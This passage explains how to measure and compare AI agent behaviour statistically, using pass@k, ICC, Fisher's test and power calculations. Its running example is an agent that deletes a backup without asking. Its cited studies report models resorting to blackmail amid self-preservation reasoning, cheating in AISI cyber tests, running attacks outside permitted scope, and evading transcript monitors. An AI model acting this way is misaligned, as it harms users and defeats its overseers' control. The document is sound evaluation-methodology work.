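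The share of borderline tasks also matters. A task that passes half the time contributes 0.25 to the average v in the formula, one that passes 90% of the time contributes 0.09, and one that always passes or always fails contributes nothing. Instability can be concentrated in a small share of cases. In the judge results for the first benchmark, 87.5% of comparisons got the same verdict in all ten repeats. On the remaining 12.5%, two repeats disagreed about 40% of the time, close to the 50% expected from coin tosses.

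This may be why noise floors differ so much between benchmarks. An agent that always succeeds on one set of tasks may succeed only half of the time on a harder set, so its verdicts vary from run to run. On an even harder set it may always fail, and its verdicts are stable again. No study here varied length and difficulty separately, so we don't know how much each contributes.

### Succeeding at least once and succeeding every time

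Two measures describe what this variation means for someone who runs an agent repeatedly. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Both are averages over the tasks. If each of N tasks has m runs, and task i succeeds in cᵢ of them, the estimates are

pass@k = (1/N) · Σᵢ [1 − C(m − cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)]

pass^k = (1/N) · Σᵢ [C(cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)]

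where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The second formula is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. Suppose an agent asks before deleting the backup in 9 of 10 runs. Half of all groups of five include the one run in which it did not ask, so the estimate of pass^5 is 50%. Raising the observed rate to the fifth power would give 59%, and that shortcut is too high on average because it allows the same successful run to count several times.

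pass@k suits tasks where a person or program can check the attempts and keep a good one, such as writing code that has reliable tests. If an agent acts on real files, a good attempt doesn't undo the harm from a bad one, so pass^k is more relevant.

Bjarnason and colleagues report that DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym, at its default temperature, solves 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt (pass@1), 52.9% at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5). If the agent always solved some tasks and never solved the rest, all three figures would be 34.4%. If it had the same 34.4% chance on every task, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%. The agent falls between these extremes. It solves some tasks reliably, some never and many only some of the time. Devstral-2 on nano-agent is steadier, at 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1% on the same measures. Retrying helped most at temperature zero,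 where Devstral-2 on R2E-Gym went from 35.4% with one attempt to about 60% with five.

These figures can also be used to check the independence assumption. Subtracting pass^5 from pass@5 gives the share of tasks with mixed results across five runs, which is 37.4% for DeepSWE-preview. For any single task, a mixed result in five runs is between 1.875 and 2.5 times as likely as a disagreement between two runs, so two runs of DeepSWE-preview disagree on roughly 15% to 20% of tasks. If tasks were independent, the standard deviation would be 1.2 to 1.4 points, and the observed value is 1.5. For Devstral-2, the same calculation gives 11% to 14% disagreement and a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.2 points, and the observed value is 1.1. If server problems or other shared causes were affecting many tasks together, the observed values should be clearly larger than the calculated ones.

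### Intraclass correlation

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose a single number for the stability of an evaluation, the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It has long been a standard measure in medicine and psychology, where researchers use it to find out whether repeated measurements of the same patient agree. The formula is

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

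where σ_b² is the variance between tasks, which arises because some are harder than others, and σ_w² is the variance within a task, from one run to the next. An ICC of 1 means that every task always gives the same verdict. An ICC of 0 means that all tasks have the same chance of success, so a single verdict reveals nothing about which tasks are harder. Following guidelines from medical research, Mustahsan and colleagues call values of 0.75 or more good, 0.50 to 0.75 moderate and anything lower poor.

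Researchers ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each question of GAIA, a benchmark of questions that need reasoning and tools. On the two easier levels, the intraclass correlation (ICC) was between 0.56 and 0.66 for GPT-4o and between 0.75 and 0.77 for GPT-5. On the hardest level, GPT-4o had an accuracy of 6.6% and an ICC of 0.304, while GPT-5 had an accuracy of 44.2% and an ICC of 0.629. The within-task variance includes random sampling by the models, timeouts after 120 seconds and inconsistent grading by the model that scored the answers, so these figures don't isolate the variation at temperature zero. The ICC estimates stabilized after 8 to 16 runs per question for structured tasks but needed 32 or more for complex reasoning, so measuring the ICC well costs far more than a typical evaluation.

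The paper reads the higher ICC on the hardest level as a sign that GPT-5 is more consistent. For pass/fail verdicts, though, we can convert an ICC into the share of tasks on which two runs disagree:

D = 2μ(1 − μ)(1 − ICC)

Here μ is the accuracy. This gives verdicts that change on about 9% of questions for GPT-4o and 18% for GPT-5, although GPT-5's ICC is also twice as high. GPT-4o fails almost every question, so its verdicts vary little in total, and the ICC measures the variation within tasks only as a share of that total.

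At equal accuracy, a higher ICC means a lower disagreement rate. Two agents that both score 73%, with ICCs of 0.66 and 0.30, would have disagreement rates of 13% and 28%. When accuracy differs, the ICC may not rise even if an agent has become both more accurate and more consistent. If an agent's chance of success rises from 50% to 90% on every task, its disagreement rate falls from 50% to 18%, but its ICC is zero both before and after. This improvement would fail the test that Mustahsan and colleagues recommend for replacing one component agent with another, which is to trust an accuracy improvement only if the ICC improves too.

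## What one run of each configuration can show

In the backup example, A ("Work efficiently") deleted the backup without asking in its only run, and B ("Work carefully") asked first. This is very weak evidence that their rates of deleting without asking differ.

### The arithmetic of one run each

Suppose the line in the prompt makes no difference, and both configurations delete the backup without asking with probability p. One run of each will then give different results with probability 2p(1 − p), the same as for two runs of one configuration. This is 18% if p is 10%, 42% if p is 30%, and 50%, its maximum, if p is 50%. Unless the behaviour is rare or nearly universal, two runs will often differ even when the line has no effect.

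To measure how much evidence the split provides, we can compare how probable it is under two hypotheses. Suppose that beforehand we consider every rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. If A and B share one rate, the probability that A deletes and B asks is the average of p(1 − p) over all values of p:

∫₀¹ p(1 − p) dp = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6

If the two rates are unrelated, A deletes and B asks with an average probability of 1/2 each, so the observed split has a probability of 1/4. The split is therefore only 1.5 times as likely under "different" as under "same", where its probability is 1/6. Someone who began at 50% for each hypothesis should now put 60% on "different".

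The ratio depends on the starting assumptions. If most rates are close to 0 or 1, chance splits are rarer, so a split is stronger evidence of a real difference. Suppose a behaviour occurs half of the time on average across tasks, and two runs of one configuration disagree on a share D of them. The ratio is then 1/(2D), or between 2.5 and 5 for the 10% to 20% disagreement that is common on coding benchmarks. This still assumes that a real difference would make B's rate unrelated to A's, and changing one word in a prompt probably has a smaller effect. If A's rate is 60% and B's is 40%, the observed split has a probability of 36%, compared with 25% if both rates are 50%, so the ratio is only 1.44.

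Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, needs no starting assumptions about the rates. If the configurations were the same and exactly one of the two runs deleted the backup, that run would be A's half of the time. The one-sided p-value is therefore 0.5, and the two-sided p-value is 1, which means no evidence of a difference. No other result from one run of each configuration would give a smaller p-value.

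B's run also leaves B's own rate almost completely open. If B deletes the backup with probability p, then n independent runs all lack a deletion with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper limit on the rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a configuration makes no deletion in one run, the 95% upper confidence limit on its deletion rate is 95%. Ten runs without a deletion lower that limit to 26%. By the same reasoning, A's deletion in its single run rules out only deletion rates below 5%.

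### A gain that vanished on repetition

One run per task can mislead in the same way when the result is a score. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a comparison of two configurations on five coding tasks. One configuration's average score was 0.054 higher. Its lead of 0.300 on a single task added 0.060 to that difference, so it scored slightly lower than the other configuration on the remaining four tasks combined.

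Jarmak then ran both configurations three times on every task. On the task with the large gain, both scored 0.800 every time. The gain had come from one unusually low baseline score. The average lead shrank to 0.0035, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074.

The agents may have varied more than these steady scores suggest, because a fixed set of tests can give very different trajectories the same score. Jarmak therefore limits the conclusion to the five tasks. Singling out the task with the largest gain makes the problem worse, because an unusually large gap is more likely to include a lucky or unlucky run. Benchmark totals are safer, but Bjarnason and colleagues warn that even a 3-point gain in a total could be pure chance if it comes from a single run.

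### When one run is enough

One run is enough when the claim is only that something can happen. It can also be enough when the difference follows from how the researcher built the configurations. Suppose the harness gives A a delete tool and gives B no means of deleting files. The researcher knows from the code that B can't delete the backup, so a run of B only confirms that the harness applied the change. The check is worth making, because an agent without a delete tool may still have a shell that can delete files. The code doesn't determine what B will do instead. B may ask the user, move the backup or declare the task finished, and the researcher would need repeated runs to learn how often it does each.

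A single new run can also be some evidence of a difference if many baseline runs already exist. Suppose the agent asked first in all 19 runs of B. The researcher then changes the prompt again, and in the first run of the new configuration the agent deletes the backup without asking. If the change made no difference, the 20 runs are interchangeable, and the one unapproved deletion was equally likely to occur in any of them. The probability that it occurred in the new run is 1/20, so p = 0.05. With only five baseline runs, p would be 1/6, or 0.17. If the agent had also deleted the backup without asking in one of the 19 baseline runs, p would be 2/20, or 0.10.

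This works only if the researcher named the behaviour before reading the new run, because almost any long trajectory contains something that the previous 19 lack. Suppose 100 independent behaviours each occur in 5% of runs. Even with the configuration unchanged, a 20th run would have about an 85% chance of showing at least one behaviour that was absent from the first 19. The new run must also use the same conditions as the baseline.

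### If runs repeat exactly

The calculations so far apply only if repeated runs can turn out differently. With batch-invariant kernels, a fixed seed and a frozen copy of the folder, every repeat gives the same result, so one run of each configuration is enough to measure both rates under those exact conditions (1 for A and 0 for B).

If two runs differ in only one line of input, and each repeats exactly when rerun, then the edit to that line, rather than luck, must have changed the trajectory. A developer investigating a particular accident may need nothing more.

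However, the researcher learns only about those exact conditions. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) compares a run with all its inputs fixed to a simulation with a fixed random seed. The run repeats exactly, but the simulation can still produce a range of results with other seeds, and rerunning it with the same seed provides no information about them. If the researcher wants to generalise to other seeds, ten exact copies of a run therefore count as one observation, and the upper limit is still 95%, not 26%.

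It is also unclear whether the meaning of the edit mattered. Any edit changes the tokens the model reads, so even an extra space or a synonym might change which of two almost equally likely tokens it picks next, and the agent might then act differently. If "Please work efficiently" would also have made the agent ask, the researcher has no reason to attribute the change to the idea of being careful.

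Fixing content-free state, such as the hash seed, also hides how much the result depends on the value chosen. In tests by Bounite and Iklassov, one defence lowered an agent's attack success rate by 4.5 points under one hash seed and 1.8 points under another.

The transcript may not supply the missing explanation, because the reason an agent states may have had little to do with its action. B might write that it should be careful and then ask, for instance, without the first having led to the second. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied runs in which four reasoning models resorted to blackmail, sometimes after writing that their own survival came first. The researchers generated the rest of the text 100 times from each sentence in the reasoning, then looked at versions in which the idea of self-preservation never returned. Its absence hardly changed the outcomes,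 although someone who read only one of these transcripts could easily have blamed self-preservation for the blackmail. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

### Comparing the edit with other edits

To find out whether the meaning of the edit mattered, the researcher can test several rewordings of A and B that keep the meaning of each. These might include "Be efficient" and "Please work efficiently" for A, and "Be careful" and "Work with care" for B. If the agent deletes the backup under nearly all versions of A and asks first under nearly all versions of B, the meaning is a plausible explanation. If the agent's behavior varies across the versions of A, almost any edit could have produced the original result.

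The calculation with 19 baseline runs applies here too. Suppose 19 wordings of A's instruction all lead the agent to delete the backup, and B's instruction, "Work carefully", leads it to ask. If only superficial features of the wording mattered, and the 20 wordings were interchangeable in that respect, the odd result would be equally likely to come from any of them, so p = 0.05. The researcher also needs several wordings of B, because "carefully" might have an effect that "with care" lacks. So the researcher has to sample wordings even if the server is perfectly repeatable.

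Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show in *Compared to What?* how much difference such a control can make. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they instead kept the gender and reworded one sentence per question, the model changed 14.1% of its answers. The two rates are statistically indistinguishable, so the first is not evidence of any special sensitivity to gender. Changing the gender in a text always changes its wording too, so they call every such edit a compound treatment.

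A fair control should also change the prompt about as much as the edit being tested. In their main method, Yang and colleagues have a language model reword each prompt, changing roughly the same share of tokens as the targeted edit. When they used this control to re-examine a published study of how patients' gender and writing style affect medical advice from language models, they found an effect beyond that of rewording in only 5 of 120 tests. But a gender bias remained clearly visible when models inferred people's occupations from short biographies.

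The direction of the changes matters as well as their number. Rewording A's line might make the agent ask on some tasks and delete on others, while the word "carefully" moves it towards asking nearly every time. Both edits could change the same number of verdicts, but only the second would have a consistent effect. Yang and colleagues therefore also use a regression to estimate an effect's direction and size.

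Greedy decoding is useful in such designs because sampling adds no random difference between the two halves of a comparison. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, used it to study agents that have to move files without touching locked ones. For each of two models, they took 150 decision points from saved runs and generated the next command twice at each point, using histories that were identical except that one included an announcement that a file's lock had been switched.

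They scored each pair by whether the agent's decision to move the file changed in the direction the announcement called for, and averaged the scores on a scale from −1 to 1. When the agent could see its earlier notes, Qwen3-8B scored 0.07 if it acted at once and 0.33 if it reasoned first. The average can be near zero even when many commands changed, if the changes cancel out, so any single pair would have been as hard to interpret as the runs of A and B.

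In a related test, an equally long row of dots replaced the model's reasoning. The dots did not reproduce the benefit of reasoning, so the extra length alone could not explain that benefit.

### Rewordings and reruns in function calling

*Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured how much results varied when the same tasks were reworded and when they were rerun. The 150 tasks came from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, in which a model reads a request and a set of tool definitions and writes the appropriate calls. A program checks the calls against accepted answers without executing them. Three hosted models attempted every task ten times at temperature zero, and each of four rewordings five times. The rewordings removed surplus spaces, put neutral labels around the request, or added a general instruction before or after the request to use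 the tools.

Rerunning changed the verdict on only one to four of the 150 tasks over ten attempts, depending on the model. The audit's main finding is that rewording produced a spread 11 to 58 times larger than rerunning did.

That ratio appears to compare figures on two different scales. The rerun figure seems to be the standard deviation of the difference between two whole scores, each an average over 150 tasks. The rewording figure seems to be the standard deviation of the difference on a single task, where the difference can only be −1, 0 or 1. Averaging over 150 independent tasks divides a standard deviation by √150, or about 12, so the ratio would be about 12 even if rewording added no variation.

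The accuracies support this reading. Each model's accuracy stayed within about 2 points across the four rewordings, which is hard to reconcile with a typical spread of 10 to 19 points between scores. An appendix to the audit also gives the rerun spread for single tasks, with a caution that it is not comparable with the main rerun figures. The table uses the appendix figures so that both spreads are on the same scale. It gives them in percentage points and combines the two groups of rerun pairs for each Llama model.

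| Model | Published ratio | Rerun spread on single tasks | Median rewording spread on single tasks | Recalculated ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58 | 3.7 | 16.3 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11 | 10.1 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16 | 11 | 18.5 | 1.7 |

Rewording still mattered more than rerunning for two of the models, but by much less than the headline suggests. For Llama 3.3 70B, it made no visible difference. The ratio of 4.4 is also very uncertain, because the rerun spread behind it apparently comes from one changed verdict out of 1,500. Two runs with different wordings disagreed on roughly 1% to 3.5% of tasks, compared with 0.1% to 1.2% for two runs with the same wording.

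Chen and colleagues advise researchers to spend their budget on rewordings or more tasks instead of more reruns, which still seems reasonable for short function calls like these. They warn against applying the results to agents whose errors develop over many steps, and coding agents often change 10% to 20% of their verdicts between identical runs. Still, the audit gives some support to the objection about meaning, because edits that left the request unchanged altered some of the smallest model's verdicts, even though its reruns were almost perfectly repeatable.

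### What greedy runs leave out

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) object to deterministic inference on broader grounds. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, but greedy decoding reveals only one of them. In the example with three tokens, "delete" had a probability of 42% at temperature 1 but would never appear at temperature zero. A researcher testing that agent at zero would see it ask every time, while people using it at 1 would often see it delete.

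This is a serious limitation for safety tests, because the model may rarely rank the dangerous action first. If an exactly deterministic run doesn't show that action, repeating it won't either, but enough runs sampled at the temperature people actually use can.

The experiments in *Stochastic CHAOS* are weaker than this argument. In one, Joshi and colleagues compared a single greedy answer with a majority vote over ten sampled answers on four language-understanding tasks. They measured how much of its accuracy each method kept when the questions were reworded. For Claude, voting kept 85% to 91% and greedy decoding kept 79% to 82%. But a vote over ten answers can improve accuracy by itself, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sampling. Comparing greedy accuracy with the average accuracy of single samples would have been fairer. The point about hidden behaviours doesn't depend on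 these results, since it follows from how greedy decoding works.

Joshi and colleagues accept that deterministic modes are indispensable for debugging and for regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. In the backup example, a pair of deterministic runs could help the researcher find the first step where the new line changed what the agent did. To estimate how often users would lose a backup, the researcher would still have to run the agent repeatedly with those users' settings.

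## How many runs a difference in behaviour needs

Suppose the researcher runs A and B n times each on the backup folder and counts the runs in which each deletes the backup without asking. The n needed depends mostly on how far apart the two deletion rates are. A very large difference can show up in a handful of runs, but a modest one takes dozens or hundreds.

The calculations below assume that the runs are independent. Exact repeats add no information, so the researcher has to let details such as the hash seed and the tool order vary from run to run.

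### The fewest runs that can show a difference

The most extreme result possible is that A deletes the backup in all n runs and B in none. If the prompt made no difference, the n deletions could have fallen on any n of the 2n runs with equal probability. Only two of those arrangements are this extreme, one for each direction, so the two-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test is

p = 2 / C(2n, n)

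With three runs of each configuration, the smallest two-sided p-value an exact test can give is 2/20, or 0.10. With four runs of each, it is 2/70, or 0.029. A comparison therefore needs at least four runs of each configuration to reach significance at the 5% level.

With four runs each, a single exception makes the difference non-significant, because four deletions against one gives p = 0.14. Even if A's true rate is 90% and B's is 10%, four against none appears only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). With five runs each, the difference is still significant with one exception, because five against one gives p = 0.048.

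The two groups don't need the same number of runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed a simulated network attack in all 12 of its runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never completed it. Two failed attempts by the older model would be enough to give p = 0.011, though one would give only p = 0.077. The difference between the models is therefore convincing even if the older one made few attempts. The newer model's true success rate could still be well below 100%, since the 95% lower limit after 12 successes in 12 runs is 78%.

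When one configuration never shows the behaviour, whether the difference is significant depends much more on the number of occurrences in the other configuration than on the number of runs. With 10 or 20 runs each, five deletions against none are significant and four are not. With 50 or 100 runs each, it takes six. If the prompt had no effect, each deletion would be about equally likely to come from either configuration, so the probability that all six came from the same one would be about 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 0.03. If the behaviour occurs in 2% of runs, the researcher would need about 300 runs to expect six occurrences.

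### Planning for two rates

To plan a comparison, the researcher chooses the smallest difference worth detecting and the power, which is the probability that the test will detect a difference of that size. Suppose the true rates are p₁ and p₂. The observed difference then varies around p₁ − p₂ with a standard error of

√([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n)

A two-sided test at the 5% level calls a difference significant if it exceeds about 1.96 standard errors. For 80% power, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, because a normally distributed estimate falls more than 0.84 standard errors below its true value 20% of the time. Setting p₁ − p₂ equal to 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors and solving for n gives

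n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| True rates | Runs of each configuration, by the formula | Runs of each configuration, with Fisher's exact test |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 90% | 3 | 7 |
| 10% and 50% | 17 | 23 |
| 20% and 40% | 79 | about 90 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 | about 405 |
| 5% and 10% | 432 | about 470 |
| 0.5% and 1% | 4,670 | about 5,070 |

The formula fails in the first row, where it gives three runs each, too few to ever produce a significant result. It treats the observed difference as a continuous, normally distributed variable, but counts are whole numbers. The false-positive rate of Fisher's test is therefore usually well below 5%, because counting the next possible result as significant would push it above 5%. For 10% against 50%, the formula gives 17 runs, but Fisher's test then has a power of only 63%. The exact requirement, found by adding up the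 probabilities of all the significant results, is 23 runs. As a rule of thumb, adding 2 / |p₁ − p₂| to the formula's answer comes close to the exact requirement, and the last three rows of the table use this approximation.

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs needed if the rates stay in the middle of the range. Rates near zero vary less, so a gap of a given size is easier to detect there, but the gaps that matter are also smaller. Raising the power from 80% to 90% replaces 0.84 with 1.28 and requires about a third more runs.

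Using too few runs makes real differences easy to miss and exaggerates those that are detected. With ten runs each, Fisher's test is significant only if the observed rates differ by at least 50 percentage points. If the true rates are 20% and 40%, about 6% of comparisons are significant, and all of these overstate the 20-point difference by a factor of at least 2.5. A researcher who publishes only the significant comparisons from many small experiments will report effects that are far too large.

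### Reporting a rate

A count such as "2 of 10" needs an interval that shows which true rates could plausibly have produced it. Many evaluations use p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed rate and n is the number of runs. For 2 of 10 this gives −5% to 45%, which includes impossible negative rates. For 0 of 10 it gives exactly 0% to 0%, even though ten runs can't prove that something never happens.

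Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this method on simulated evaluations whose true rates they knew. Its 95% intervals contained the true rate too rarely, and even with 100 observations they did so only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval did much better. It is

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95%. The formula comes from testing every possible true rate against the data and keeping those that the test does not reject. For 2 of 10 it gives 6% to 51%, and for 7 of 10 it gives 40% to 89%. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which some safety papers use, guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than it needs to be, so Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson's.

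If none of n runs shows the behaviour, the upper end of the Wilson interval is z²/(n + z²), or 28% for ten runs. The one-sided limit used earlier, which puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side, gives 26%. The one-sided limit is the natural choice for claims that a rate is below some level. With it, 59 runs without the behaviour are needed to support a claim that the rate is below 5%, and 299 for a claim that it is below 1%.

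Those counts are enough only if the behaviour never occurs in any of the runs. An agent with a true rate of 0.5% is below the 1% threshold, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without an occurrence. Reliably supporting a claim of "below 1%" requires either a much lower true rate or many more runs.

Showing that one rate is below a limit takes far fewer runs than comparing two rates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes this distinction for tests of harmful responses. Detecting a difference between harm rates of 0.5% and 1% takes about 4,670 prompts per model, as in the table. A comparison using HarmBench, a widely used set of 400 harmful requests, would detect that difference only 18.7% of the time, even with a one-sided test. But if a model gave no harmful responses to 400 prompts, that would be enough to conclude that its rate is below 1%.

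### Two of ten against seven of ten

Suppose A deletes the backup without asking in 7 of 10 runs and B in 2 of 10. Fisher's test gives p = 0.07, which is not significant. The two Wilson intervals overlap, but intervals can overlap even when the difference between the rates is significant. The researcher may also care less about significance than about the probability that B is the safer configuration.

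A Bayesian calculation answers that question directly. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible rates before anyone has seen the data, and updates it. For rates, the convenient choice is the beta distribution. Beta(1, 1) treats all rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and after k occurrences in n runs it becomes

Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k)

A's rate therefore has the distribution Beta(8, 4), with a mean of 67%, and B's has Beta(3, 9), with a mean of 25%. One can estimate the probability that A's rate is higher by drawing many random pairs, one rate from each distribution, and counting how often A's is higher. The exact probability is 98.5%. The same draws give a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 74 percentage points for the difference, and a probability of about 95% that the difference exceeds 10 points. That last probability may be the most useful figure if a difference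 of less than 10 points would not justify changing the prompt.

The 98.5% seems much stronger than a p-value of 0.07, partly because the calculation assumes that the rates differ at least slightly and estimates only which is higher. If the researcher instead gives a 50% probability to A and B having exactly the same rate, the data are 5.4 times as likely under different rates as under equal rates, and the probability that the rates differ is 84%. Under the same assumptions, one run of each configuration, with a deletion by A and none by B, gave a ratio of 1.5. Ten runs of each provide considerably stronger evidence than one, but a one-word change might still have had no effect.

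The prior also matters at this sample size. Beta(1, 1) has about the weight of two imaginary runs, one with a deletion and one without. A researcher who expects rates nearer the middle might use Beta(5, 5), which is equivalent to ten imaginary runs. The probability that A's rate is higher then falls to 95%. With a hundred real runs of each configuration, the choice between these priors would hardly matter. It is sensible to fix the prior before the experiment and to report the raw counts, so that readers can repeat the calculation with their own priors.

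### Differences between benchmark scores

For a benchmark, each full pass over the tasks produces one score. Let s be the run-to-run standard deviation of that score. The average of n scores has a variance of s²/n, and the difference between two such averages has a variance of 2s²/n. Requiring the true difference d to equal 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors, as before, gives

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · s² / d²

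which is close to 16 s²/d². The table applies the formula to the lowest, median and highest standard deviations that Bjarnason and colleagues measured on SWE-bench Verified. The counts match the ones they published.

| True difference in score | s = 0.7 points | s = 1.5 points | s = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

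Each run is a full pass over 500 tasks, so nine runs of each of the two configurations produce 9,000 trajectories. The runs cover only those 500 tasks, so a claim about other tasks needs a different calculation.

The rows that list a single run apply only if s is already known, as the formula assumes. One run of each configuration gives two scores and no information about the spread of either, so a researcher who has only those scores can't calculate a standard error or test the difference between them, however large it is.

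A test with two runs each is possible but weak. When the researcher estimates s from those same runs, the test should use Student's t distribution, which raises the threshold from 1.96 to 4.30. The table recommends two runs each for a 5-point difference with s = 1.5, but the t-test then has about 45% power, not 80%. Three runs each raise the power above 80%. The correction is minor for larger counts, where the requirement of 9 runs becomes 10.

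A pilot experiment of three runs is too small to estimate the standard deviation reliably. The 95% confidence interval extends from about 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimate, so if the estimate is 1.5, the true value could be anywhere from 0.8 to 9.4. The number of runs needed depends on the square of the standard deviation, so detecting a 2-point difference could take anywhere from 3 runs to nearly 350.

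The table's one-run rows are reasonable for the same benchmark and similar agents, because Bjarnason and colleagues measured s there from ten runs of each of 12 configurations. A 10-point gap between two single runs is then very probably real, since it would be significant even with a standard deviation of 3 points. On another benchmark, the table's run counts can be too low. With 50 tasks, if 20% of the verdicts change between identical runs, s is about 4.5 points, and a 10-point difference needs four runs of each configuration.

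Estimating s from individual verdicts takes fewer runs than estimating it from total scores. For N independent tasks, the earlier formula for D, the share of verdicts that change between two runs, gives s = √(D / 2N). If 100 of 500 verdicts change between two runs, D is 20%, with a 95% interval of about 16.5% to 23.5%, which puts s between 1.3 and 1.5 points. This is far more precise than an estimate from three total scores. But the formula assumes that the tasks are independent, so the estimate is worth checking against the spread of the total scores once there are enough runs.

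### How the formula fares in a large experiment

A comparison on a single task can need just as many runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a working program that predicts flight delays. They scored each result by its AUC, the probability that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. They tested three agents with two models each, and each pairing made 52 attempts under fixed settings.

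The standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107 for the typical pairing, larger than the gap of 0.0095 between the best and worst pairing averages. When pairings were compared using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. By the formula, telling the agents apart would take 39 to 113 runs of each. The models came from hosted services, so the spread includes any effects of changes the providers made during the experiment.

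A larger model from the same family scored 0.0091 higher on average than the smaller one, a difference more than seven standard errors from zero. Even with such a clear difference in averages, comparing one run of each model still favoured the smaller one 28% of the time.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also found that keeping the best of three programs that followed the rules, chosen using data available to the agents, raised the typical score by 0.0081 over a single attempt. A team that only wants a good program can therefore stop after three attempts, even if it doesn't know which agent is better.

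The experiment also shows how little data on rare behaviour is left once runs are split into groups. In 10 of the 312 runs, the agent delivered a program that broke the task's data rules, a rate of 3.2% with a Wilson interval of 1.8% to 5.8%. This overall rate is useful, but comparing pairings is harder. If two pairings have 52 runs each and one has no violations, the other needs at least six, a rate of 11.5%, for the difference to be significant.

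*The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) compares methods that improve agents automatically, where each repetition of a method produces a different agent. It therefore replaces s² with τ² + σ²/M, where τ² is the variance between the agents a method produces, σ² is the variance when the same agent repeats the evaluation, and M is the number of evaluations per agent. Extra evaluations shrink only σ²/M. On the paper's four benchmarks, distinguishing typical pairs of methods needed 5, 10, 19 and 23 repetitions, and with many evaluations of each agent those numbers would fall to about 1, 5, 9 and 3. The "1" again assumes that both variances are known. The same reasoning applies to comparing two ways of writing a careful prompt, since rerunning one prompt a hundred times can't show how much another prompt written the same way would differ.

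### What published safety evaluations could detect

In 2026 AISI measured how often five models cheated in its cybersecurity tests, where an agent has to find a hidden string in a simulated system without leaving the permitted scope. Each model made 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports 67 cheating runs for GPT-5.4. The other counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

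| Model | Runs with attempted cheating, out of 475 | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67 | 14.1% | 11.3–17.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60 | 12.6% | 9.9–15.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54 | 11.4% | 8.8–14.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43 | 9.1% | 6.8–12.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 7.8% | 5.7–10.6% |

By the formula, 475 runs per model give 80% power to distinguish a rate of 10% from one of about 16% or about 5%. The gap between the highest and lowest rates is 6.3 points (p ≈ 0.002), which is unlikely to be chance even after allowing for the ten possible pairs of models. The gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 has a p-value of about 0.2, and the order of the three OpenAI models could easily change in a repeat. These calculations treat the runs as independent. If many runs were repeated attempts at the same few tasks, the evidence is weaker than 475 independent runs per model would provide.

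More runs would not correct errors in the measurement itself. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that a language model searched the transcripts for cheating and may have missed some, so the rates are lower bounds. If one model cheats in ways that are harder to spot, its rate will look too low however many runs there are. AISI also lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so the monitor may have missed some of their attempts.

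Percentages can be nearly impossible to interpret without run counts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) covers another AISI test, in which agents could plant malicious code in simulated software projects outside the permitted scope. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. The article gives no run counts. If the models had equal numbers of runs, each had at least 48, and exactly 48 would mean 14 attacks against 3, with p = 0.006. But 7 attacks in 24 runs against 1 in 16 would round to the same percentages, with p = 0.11. Even with 48 runs each, the evidence for a difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 would be weak, because three attacks against none gives p = 0.24.

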